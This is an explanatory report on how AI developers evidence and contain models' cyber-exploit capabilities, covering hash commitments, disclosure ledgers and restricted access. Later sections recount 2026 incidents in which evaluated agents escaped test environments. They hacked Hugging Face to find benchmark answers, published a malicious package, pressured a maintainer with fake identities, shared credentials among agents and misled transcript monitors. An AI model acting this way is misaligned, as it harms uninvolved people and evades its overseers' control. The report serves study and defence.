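One test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of a register, one of the processor's internal memory slots. Such control is often a step towards a full exploit.

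The figure of 181 is a count of successful attempts, many of which may rely on the same few flaws. The test program imitated only the part of Firefox that runs web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines it. An exploit that worked in the test would have needed at least one more flaw to take over a user's computer. The difference between the two models is still convincing because both attacked the same weakened target.

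A second test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The models had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters these programs. The researchers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest steps and a handful on the third and fourth, and it took full control of ten programs, all of which had the latest patches.

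Anthropic also hired security contractors to check the model's reports by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Based on this agreement, Carlini and colleagues estimated that they had probably found over a thousand other critical flaws.

That estimate now looks too high. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for November 2 compares Claude's ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings by several Claude models. Exact agreement was similar, at 88%, though a model that rated everything as high would have matched the firms 65% of the time. The firms agreed with 1,079 of the 1,128 findings that Claude had called high (96%), but with 170 of the 302 it had called critical (56%). In all, the firms rated 189 findings critical, compared with Claude's 302. If the same pattern held for the flaws Anthropic had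 in April, the number of critical ones would be over a third lower than the model's ratings implied.

### Describing most flaws and showing a few

Carlini and colleagues described most of the unfixed flaws only in general terms. They wrote, for example, that the model had found ways to log in to web applications without a password and a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart when they share a computer. Readers can't check these claims, and even a vague description can help an attacker. They called the unnamed monitor memory-safe, meaning its programming language is supposed to prevent memory errors. Few widely used monitors fit that description, so an attacker could have drawn up a short list of possible targets.

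The researchers gave full details of three flaws that developers had fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system let anyone on the network crash a machine, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD gave an attacker complete control of a server. A 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg would probably be hard to exploit. These accounts are the best evidence in the April post that the model could find zero-days, because anyone can compare them with the public code.

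However, readers can learn little about thousands of flaws from three examples. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones. If so, the examples understate what the model can do. But the researchers also chose which of the fixed flaws to feature, and had an obvious reason to choose impressive ones.

Anthropic also reported some failures, which makes its other claims a little easier to believe. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but failed to exploit any of them. It also failed to write a working exploit for the virtual machine monitor.

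### Old flaws as substitutes

Anthropic could show the model's skill at writing exploits more openly by using N-days, which are flaws that have already been publicly disclosed. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws reported in 2024 and 2025, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. They then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded. The researchers published detailed accounts of two of the exploits, one of which took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000.

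The researchers could run each exploit to see whether it worked, but they were less sure that their explanations were correct, since none of the researchers was a kernel developer. They judged the explanations safe to publish because fixes for the flaws had been available for over a year and the exploits needed a permission that most well-secured machines disable.

Memory may have helped the model, as in other tests on published flaws. In a few cases it referred to published guides to exploiting the flaw it was working on. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days. But readers can't see those exploits, and the N-days were supposed to support the claim that the model could write them, so the argument is circular. Newer flaws would have avoided this problem, but they would have been riskier to write about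 because fewer people would have installed the fixes.

### How a hash commitment works

For some of the flaws it could not describe, Anthropic published hash commitments. A hash commitment lets someone prove later that they had a particular document on an earlier date. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator saves the report or the exploit as a file.
2. A hash function, which is a public mathematical procedure, turns the file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
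3. The evaluator publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
4. When the flaw is no longer dangerous, the evaluator publishes the file.
5. Anyone can put the file through the same function and check that the result matches the string.

In April Anthropic used a function called SHA-3-224, whose output is 224 bits, or 56 characters. Someone who knew nothing about the file would need around 2<sup>224</sup> guesses to find one with the same output.

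The evaluator must also be unable to prepare two different files with the same hash and later publish whichever is more convenient. Finding such a pair is easier than matching a given hash, because any two files will do, but it would still take about 2<sup>112</sup> (5 × 10<sup>33</sup>) attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Anthropic published 15 hashes, seven for reports and eight for proofs of concept. They covered browser exploits, the virtual machine monitor, ways for an ordinary user to take over FreeBSD and Linux machines, a bypass for a phone's lock screen, a remote attack that crashes an operating system, and weaknesses in cryptography software. Some flaws have two hashes, one for the report and one for the proof of concept, so the 15 hashes probably cover about a dozen of the thousands of flaws Anthropic said it had found.

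### What a matching hash proves

If Anthropic publishes a file that matches one of its hashes, readers will know that the file existed, in exactly that form, by the time the hash appeared. They can be sure of the date only if someone else saved a copy of the web page, because Anthropic can edit it. This is a minor worry here because many people read the page the day the hashes appeared, but it would matter more for an evaluator whose website few people visit.

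A hash doesn't prove what the file contains. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". People would recognise the well-known hash of an empty file, but not the hash of a page of nonsense. Even a genuine report doesn't show that the flaw is severe or that an AI system found it. Anthropic could have bought the flaw from a human researcher and produced the same hash.

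Readers can easily forget that the hashes can't serve as proof until Anthropic publishes the files. In the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, for example, one user explained that the hashes were there to prove Anthropic already knew about further FreeBSD flaws.

A hash also protects a secret poorly if people can guess the file's contents. If an evaluator published the hash of a file containing only the name of the affected program, an attacker could hash the names of 10,000 popular programs in well under a second and see which one matched. The usual defence is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it, and to keep the number secret until the file is published. Long reports need this less, because an attacker would have to guess every word and space correctly.

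The evaluator may also release only the files that make it look good. If it published hashes for 20 suspected flaws and half turned out to be false alarms, it could release the ten good files and never mention the rest. To prevent this, it would have to promise at the start to release every file by a certain date. Anthropic promised to release all 15 documents, which addresses the problem for the hashes it published but not for the thousands of findings without a hash.

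### The public ledger

Anthropic later set up a public ledger, described in its *About this dashboard* (2026), with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each hash uses SHA-3-512, a function from the same family with a longer output, and covers a document in a fixed format. Anthropic sorts the labels in the document, removes unnecessary spaces and encodes the text in a standard way, because the same information with different spacing would give a different hash.

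The document names the project and gives the flaw's type, location and description, and the steps to reproduce it. It also records the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm at the time Anthropic made the hash. If the firm later changes its mind, the public record shows both ratings, so Anthropic can't quietly improve the model's score.

The document includes a fingerprint of the proof of concept, made with another hash function called SHA-256, but not the proof of concept itself. This is sensible because Anthropic can publish the report while keeping the exploit secret. If anyone later doubts that the exploit existed, Anthropic can show the file to a reviewer, who can check it against the fingerprint.

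| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, usually with the full document |

The ledger makes selective publication harder, though not impossible. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries. But if it withdraws an entry before publishing the details, those details stay secret. Outsiders then can't tell whether Anthropic withdrew the entry because the finding was a false alarm or because it corrected the text, since any edit creates a new hash and a new entry.

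Anthropic doesn't list a random salt among the document's contents. Most entries should be impossible to guess because their descriptions are long, but a salt would take almost no effort to add and would protect the short ones too.

Opened entries vary in how much they prove. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026) describes a flaw in a program for managing websites. According to the entry, the flaw was found by reading the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. The dashboard links the entry to a published security advisory, which is better evidence that the flaw is real than any hash.

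Outsiders have already used the ledger to find problems. About three weeks after its launch, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had featured in April was missing. The November dashboard includes it. He also found several fixes that predated Anthropic's reports. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. A commitment can't show that its author found a flaw first. Garrity also criticised Anthropic for publishing severity ratings without the measurements behind them, because readers can't tell why Claude and the firms disagree.

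### The April commitments seven months later

Anthropic said it would replace each of the 15 April hashes with a link to the matching document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. It appears not to have published any of these documents. The April post still displayed all 15 hashes in mid-July, and the November dashboard doesn't match any of its findings to them. Readers can't use the ledger to check the hashes either, because it applies a different hash function to a differently arranged document. Even an entry for the same flaw therefore has an unrelated hash.

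Some of the flaws have probably become public in other ways. One April hash was for a report on a critical flaw in cryptography software that let attackers bypass certificate checks, and Anthropic said the flaw had become public that morning. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes a certificate bypass in the Botan library. The entry dates from the same day and lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. If this is the same flaw, the April description was accurate.

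Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) is the ledger entry for the Botan flaw. It includes what appears to be the letter an Anthropic researcher sent to the maintainer. In it, he says that a language model found the flaw and that he checked it himself. Readers have to take his word for who found it. The letter mentions an attached demonstration, but the field for the proof of concept's fingerprint is blank, so the hash doesn't cover the demonstration.

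The dates in the Botan entry also conflict. Anthropic gives March 28 as the commitment date, but the document contains a creation time of May 14, so Anthropic can't have calculated the hash in March. Anthropic now warns on the dashboard that the commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the hashes. In an early version, which survives in a repost, Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's commitment date "to be proved", or words to that effect. In the November text, it promises only that readers can check later details against the hashes. This hardly matters for the Botan flaw, because the public database confirms that the flaw was known by April 7. For a flaw with no other public record, the reliable date is when an outsider first saw the hash.

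Other flaws on the November dashboard resemble the April descriptions. One is in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust, and lets a customer's system write to the host's memory. Others let an ordinary user take over a FreeBSD or Linux machine. These similarities suggest that Anthropic was describing real flaws, but only the original files can confirm that they are the same ones.

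The most alarming claims remain unconfirmed. No CVE record listed on the dashboard appears to describe the browser exploits or the lock-screen bypass. This may be because the dashboard covers only open-source software, while some of those flaws are in commercial products. Anthropic could still publish the April files for any flaws that developers have fixed, which would be an easy way to gain trust.

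### Zero-knowledge proofs of exploits

Cryptographers have a stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which can show that an exploit works without revealing it. The person with the exploit and the person checking it first agree on a precise public claim, for example that some input makes a particular version of a program write to forbidden memory within a million steps.

The person with the exploit runs the program on the secret input and records every step. Software then converts the program's rules into a list of equations. The recorded values can satisfy all the equations only if each step follows correctly from the last and the forbidden write happens. That person commits to the values, and the checker tests the equations at random in a way that reveals nothing else about the values. If a cheater had a 50% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing 40 independent tests would be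 about one in a trillion.

This already works for some real software. Academic researchers built a tool called Cheesecloth and used it to prove that older versions of OpenSSL and FFmpeg contained known flaws. Browser exploits would be much harder, because a browser performs an enormous number of steps and some exploits depend on the exact timing of events. Logic flaws are difficult for a different reason. The two sides would have to define an unauthorised login mathematically, and people could disagree about whether the definition was right.

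A zero-knowledge proof also has to reveal which program is vulnerable, or the claim would mean very little. Attackers would then know where to look, and with a model like Mythos Preview they might find the flaw quickly. For an unfixed flaw, a plain hash is safer because it reveals nothing. Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful when a vendor denies a flaw that everyone already suspects, or when users can protect themselves before a fix is ready.

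The method wouldn't help much with toxic molecules like Urbina's, because it could prove only that they scored above a threshold in a prediction model.

### Confidential review

An evaluator can also show the evidence to a few trusted outsiders. They can judge whether a flaw is severe, read the model's transcripts and check who found the flaw, none of which is possible with only a hash or a mathematical proof.

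Anthropic's contractors did some of this, but Anthropic chose and paid them. A more independent reviewer could pick 50 findings at random from the full list and try to reproduce them. If all 50 were real, the reviewer could be 95% confident that at least 94% of the list was real. If Anthropic had published a hash of every finding first, it couldn't have removed the weak ones before the reviewer drew the sample. Random selection would address selective publication much better than a promise to open 15 files.

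The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found it significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the version that Anthropic's partners received completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute did not find it reliable at attacking well-defended networks on its own. These tests are good evidence of the model's ability, but they can't confirm how many flaws Anthropic had found.

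Extra reviewers increase the risk of a leak. Government reviewers are a further concern because intelligence agencies use zero-days for spying and might prefer some flaws to stay unfixed. An evaluator could reduce both risks by having reviewers work on the evaluator's computers and by sending each report to the maintainer before the review.

### The skeptics' case

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that Anthropic's examples couldn't show how well the model performed in general. Similar models that find nearly every real flaw also report convincing flaws in correct code. The article therefore raised the question of how many false alarms the model produced before filtering. The November dashboard partly answers this question, showing that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic chooses which findings the firms review and prioritizes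 serious ones, so the confirmation rate for unfiltered output could be much lower.

The blog flyingpenguin was harsher in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. It complained that only seven of the 244 pages in Anthropic's system card dealt with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release, and that those pages had no CVE numbers, standard severity scores or baseline for comparison. Anthropic put much more detail in its separate technical post, but readers can fairly expect the main safety document to contain the evidence for its main claim.

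Skeptics also doubt that the model's discoveries were new. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that FreeBSD shared the faulty code with a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had fixed its copy in 2007. The blog argues that the model had seen this fix in its training data and simply retrieved it. This may well be true, and it weakens the claim that success on a zero-day can't come from memory. It is less reassuring about the danger, because noticing that an old fix is missing from another program is a good way to find flaws, and human experts had missed this one for over 17 years.

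Others reproduced some of the discoveries with weaker models. AISLE found that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown, but AISLE already knew where the flaws were, which makes the task much easier. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a more convincing case. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, built his own system around older Claude models and a freely downloadable model. The system found the OpenBSD flaw again and discovered new zero-days. Provos concluded that finding flaws depends more on how people organise the search than on having the best model.

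The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar experience. They had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One program is a small sample, but a much better model should have had the most to add on code that had already been heavily checked.

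Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13). It was much less sure about discovery. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credit to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found as many with the same budget.

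The skeptics are therefore mostly right that Anthropic hadn't shown a large improvement in finding flaws. Their case against its claims about exploits is weaker, because the Firefox test directly supports those claims. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* similarly concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied. Opening the April hashes wouldn't settle the dispute about discovery, because a hash can't show whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaw.

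### Restricting the model

Anthropic also restricted access to the model, because anyone who had it could have produced more exploits even if Anthropic kept its own secret. Cheng and colleagues say that the model's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the restriction. DARPA, by contrast, had released its finalists' tools in 2025.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on the same day as the test results, announced that eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model to the public. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

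Giving defenders a head start makes sense if attackers will soon have something similar. How long the head start lasts depends on other developers, and according to Schneier on Security, there was no reason to think that the model was unique. OpenAI had announced that it would also withhold GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public. If Provos is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with models that anyone can download, though turning those flaws into exploits would be harder.

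Schneier on Security also objected that a private company was deciding which critical systems to defend first. Large software companies were a sensible place to start because so many people use their products, but a hospital that relies on obscure software had no say and would suffer if Anthropic overlooked it. Secrecy among the partners also caused complaints. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic relaxed its rules on sharing findings.

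The restrictions also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. Independent researchers couldn't repeat the Firefox test or measure the false-alarm rate. Epoch AI found that some people had underestimated the model because they relied on results for an earlier, weaker version. Anthropic could have made its claims easier to check by giving a few critics access under the same conditions as its partners.

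In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, security teams that protect their own systems can apply for the first level. Approved testing teams can apply for the second, which also allows simulated attacks. The third is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to the third level.

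Anthropic now relies partly on automatic filters that block dangerous requests. It tested them with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which made five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks. For users outside the programme, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. At the programme's first level, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the second level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The filters clearly make a difference, but Anthropic ran this test itself, and a real attacker might divide an attack into requests that each look harmless. An attacker might also steal an approved user's account, so the programme's identity and security checks matter at least as much as the filters.

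## Keeping artifacts inside the test, summer 2026

Anthropic's filters and identity checks limit what outside users can get from its models. Evaluators often switch such filters off during a capability test to measure what the model can do without them. The test environment is then the main barrier between a new exploit and real systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took harmful actions outside the test environment in tests by OpenAI, by a contractor working for OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

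### What containment requires

An evaluator needs a test machine that can't reach the internet or the evaluator's other systems, even indirectly. A machine with no internet connection of its own isn't isolated if it shares a server with machines that have one.

After the test, only a few people should be able to open the artifacts, and agents in later tests should have no access. The evaluator should encrypt the files, as Urbina did with his list of predicted poisons, and keep the decryption key somewhere else.

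The evaluator also needs a record of every copy that shows where it is, who made it and when it was deleted. Without this record, nobody can be sure that every copy was deleted. A named person should be responsible for the artifacts and have the authority to stop a test. That person also has to hear about warnings, which did not always happen at OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. Many of the agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks. They suspected that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, held the solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They gained administrator-level control of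 one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmarks.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that an autonomous AI system had reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whether the intruder had affected customers' or partners' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

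OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's internal systems. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

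OpenAI handled most of the clean-up outside Hugging Face. It saved the files from the outside account before removing them from public view, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. It found no evidence of wider harm to the organisation that hosted the account. But the agents had begun storing files there on July 9, and a stranger may already have copied them before OpenAI removed them.

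Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages. They took the server offline and replaced it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication with one another was.

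Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters for blame, but Hugging Face had to do the same work either way.

### A malicious package and a rejected code change

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 runs, there were three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three involved tests by Irregular, a contractor, whose environment had internet access by mistake, although according to the prompts the models had none.

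In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. PyPI's automatic security removed the package, and Anthropic and Irregular learned about it only from the later review.

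Anthropic began that review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. By July 30 it was still trying to reach the third, but it later reported that it had told everyone affected. Its July account described the consequences for only one of the 15 systems that ran the package, so readers couldn't tell how much the other owners had to repair.

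AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but it couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agents had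 recognised that their targets were real.

AISI concedes that several of the attempts nearly succeeded and that only people's alertness stopped them. The maintainer's refusal stopped one. In another, a member of the public was suspicious of some of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither person had agreed to take part in a test.

### Where copies gather

An evaluator who deletes an exploit file may still have the exploit in the transcript, which records the commands and code the model wrote. Logs and routine backups make further copies. A developer may have far more of these records than people could read. Anthropic's widened search after July covered about 481 million transcripts.

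Contractors hold copies too, so a developer that wants to delete an artifact has to ask its contractors to delete theirs, and should settle this before the test. One contractor may work for several developers. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on July 29 that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during one of its tests. Anthropic had told Irregular about the Claude incidents two days earlier.

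Workspaces that several agents share are especially risky. OpenAI's agents had used the package server as a message board, posting credentials, commands and tools for one another. On July 19, agents using a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents had also found the material needed to decrypt the key, so an encrypted key and its decryption material should never be kept in the same place.

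One of AISI's agents left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left by another developer's agent. If evaluators don't clean up between runs, each run can start with tools made in the previous one.

Agents can also put copies on systems that the evaluator doesn't control. OpenAI's agents sent results to public text-sharing sites and published some rows from a private dataset in a public one. They downloaded another private 731-megabyte dataset, first to a stranger's application on the cloud service Modal and then to OpenAI's own systems. The evaluator can clear its own systems, but it depends on the owners of other systems to find and remove the files there.

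If a developer trains a model on transcripts that contain an exploit, the model may learn to reproduce it, creating a less obvious copy. OpenAI's research model had trained while its agents could use the message board. After OpenAI replaced the server, agents using that model set up a new message board by another method. Deleting the old messages did not remove the habit of leaving them, though this doesn't show that the model had memorised an exploit.

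Copies of the model itself can therefore be the most important ones to find. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family and locking away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later, they found another version of it still running. A complete record of copies might have helped them find it sooner.

### How long those affected waited

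OpenAI was much slower to give notice in another case. One of its models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government heard about it on September 10.

| Case | Agents reached real systems | Evaluator discovered it | Those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, though Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
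| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | Two organisations on July 27, the third later |
| AISI's runs | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub by August 4 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 |

The Australian government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. Part of that delay came before OpenAI knew, and better monitoring would be the remedy for that part. The rest lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. After identifying its own incidents, Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it could reach.

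An evaluator can notify a government before working out what happened, though it is reasonable to want to know first. The first notice needs only the time of the access, the system involved and someone to call. The owner can then replace passwords and save its access logs, which it might otherwise delete on schedule. A mistaken warning takes up some of the owner's staff time, but if a real one arrives late, someone else may already have used the same opening.

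### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

All three responded with stronger isolation. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls, and it removed the package server from its research containers. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks and will require a reason for giving agents internet access. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

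Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and a shorter pause in internal ones. The company has since moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the mistake of June 27, when responders had a warning but let the run continue. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though OpenAI had already studied the attack, which makes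 it easier to catch.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's incidents, those that review transcripts afterwards missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The filters that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably, so evaluators shouldn't rely on later review alone.

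Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, keep access keys outside the test environment and check the isolation before every evaluation. That check includes having the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic asked them to state the limits of the test as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet rather than telling it that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, when the claim would be false.

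Another of these practices, confirming that every task has a solution, is harder to apply to tasks above expert level. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks apparently encourage agents to look for a way around them. An evaluator can remove such tasks from a benchmark of known flaws, but can't know in advance whether a program contains an undiscovered flaw. Tests that search for zero-days should therefore have the strictest isolation.

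Most of these changes are meant to keep agents inside a test, or to stop them when they leave it. They don't settle how long an evaluator should keep a working exploit after a test has gone as planned.

### The case for keeping artifacts

A working exploit helps developers repair flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found in the package server to the server's maker, JFrog, and the two companies worked together to reproduce them and check the patches. Willison (2026) writes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws. With only written descriptions, the developers would have had to rebuild each exploit to test its patch.

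Stored files also help investigators. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack partly through the credentials it had saved from the outside account. If its responders had deleted those files, they would have lost one of the best clues and might have destroyed evidence in a case that Hugging Face had already reported to law enforcement.

Old transcripts can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found some that its July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. An incomplete list of which tests had internet access had delayed the discovery. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, the evidence would already have been gone. Anthropic then ran its much larger search, in which a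 first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also used transcripts to correct its first explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had written that the systems were simulated. Its researchers later ran an experiment that required both the stored transcript and the model. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

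Outside investigators need the same material. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has since called for deeper investigations, which The Decoder reports would examine how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so developers would have to keep the records at least that long.

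### The case for deleting them

A thief could steal any stored exploit, or an employee could release it by accident. The risk is highest while the flaw is unfixed, but this is also when the maintainer most needs the exploit to test a repair. Once most users have installed the patch, the exploit is less dangerous and less useful. A toxic molecule never becomes safer in this way, so the reasons for deleting its design don't weaken with time.

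The summer's incidents are a strong reason to clean up after every run by removing artifacts from places that agents can reach. Agents at both OpenAI and AISI reused what earlier ones had left. But these cases involved shared servers and public websites, so they are weak evidence about the risk of theft from a well-isolated archive and a weaker reason to destroy the last secure copy. Deletion also achieves less when another run could easily produce the same artifact, as with Urbina's molecules.

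Stolen credentials and private data should be handled differently. A stolen password stops working once its owner replaces it, so replacing it is more urgent than deleting the evaluator's copy. Private data can't be made useless this way. In one of the Claude incidents, Opus 4.7 copied users' data from a company it had attacked and deleted some of the company's records. An evaluator should tell the owner exactly what its agents took and delete its copy once the owner decides that investigators no longer need it.

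### Choices between keeping and deleting

One compromise is to save a private copy and then remove the public one, as OpenAI did with the files in the outside account. OpenAI also preserved the compromised package server's storage before replacing the server. Saving a private copy keeps the evidence and reduces the number of people who can reach it, provided the copy is isolated.

OpenAI treated the research model similarly. It stopped all training and use of the model on July 25, moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 shows why a developer might not want to delete such a model. But a stolen copy could produce new exploits indefinitely, so the model needs better protection than any single exploit.

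Another option is to keep a report and a fingerprint of the exploit but not the working code. Anthropic already does this for what it publishes in its public ledger, but deleting the code from the evaluator's own storage as well is still only a proposal. The evaluator could still recognise the file if it appeared elsewhere, but could no longer use it to test a patch. The safety gain might be small, because reports often include the steps to reproduce a flaw, and a capable model could rebuild the exploit from them.

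Fingerprints could also help with the record of copies. An evaluator could search its logs, backups and shared servers for files with the same fingerprint before declaring a deletion complete. This would find only exact copies, so it would miss code pasted into a longer transcript.

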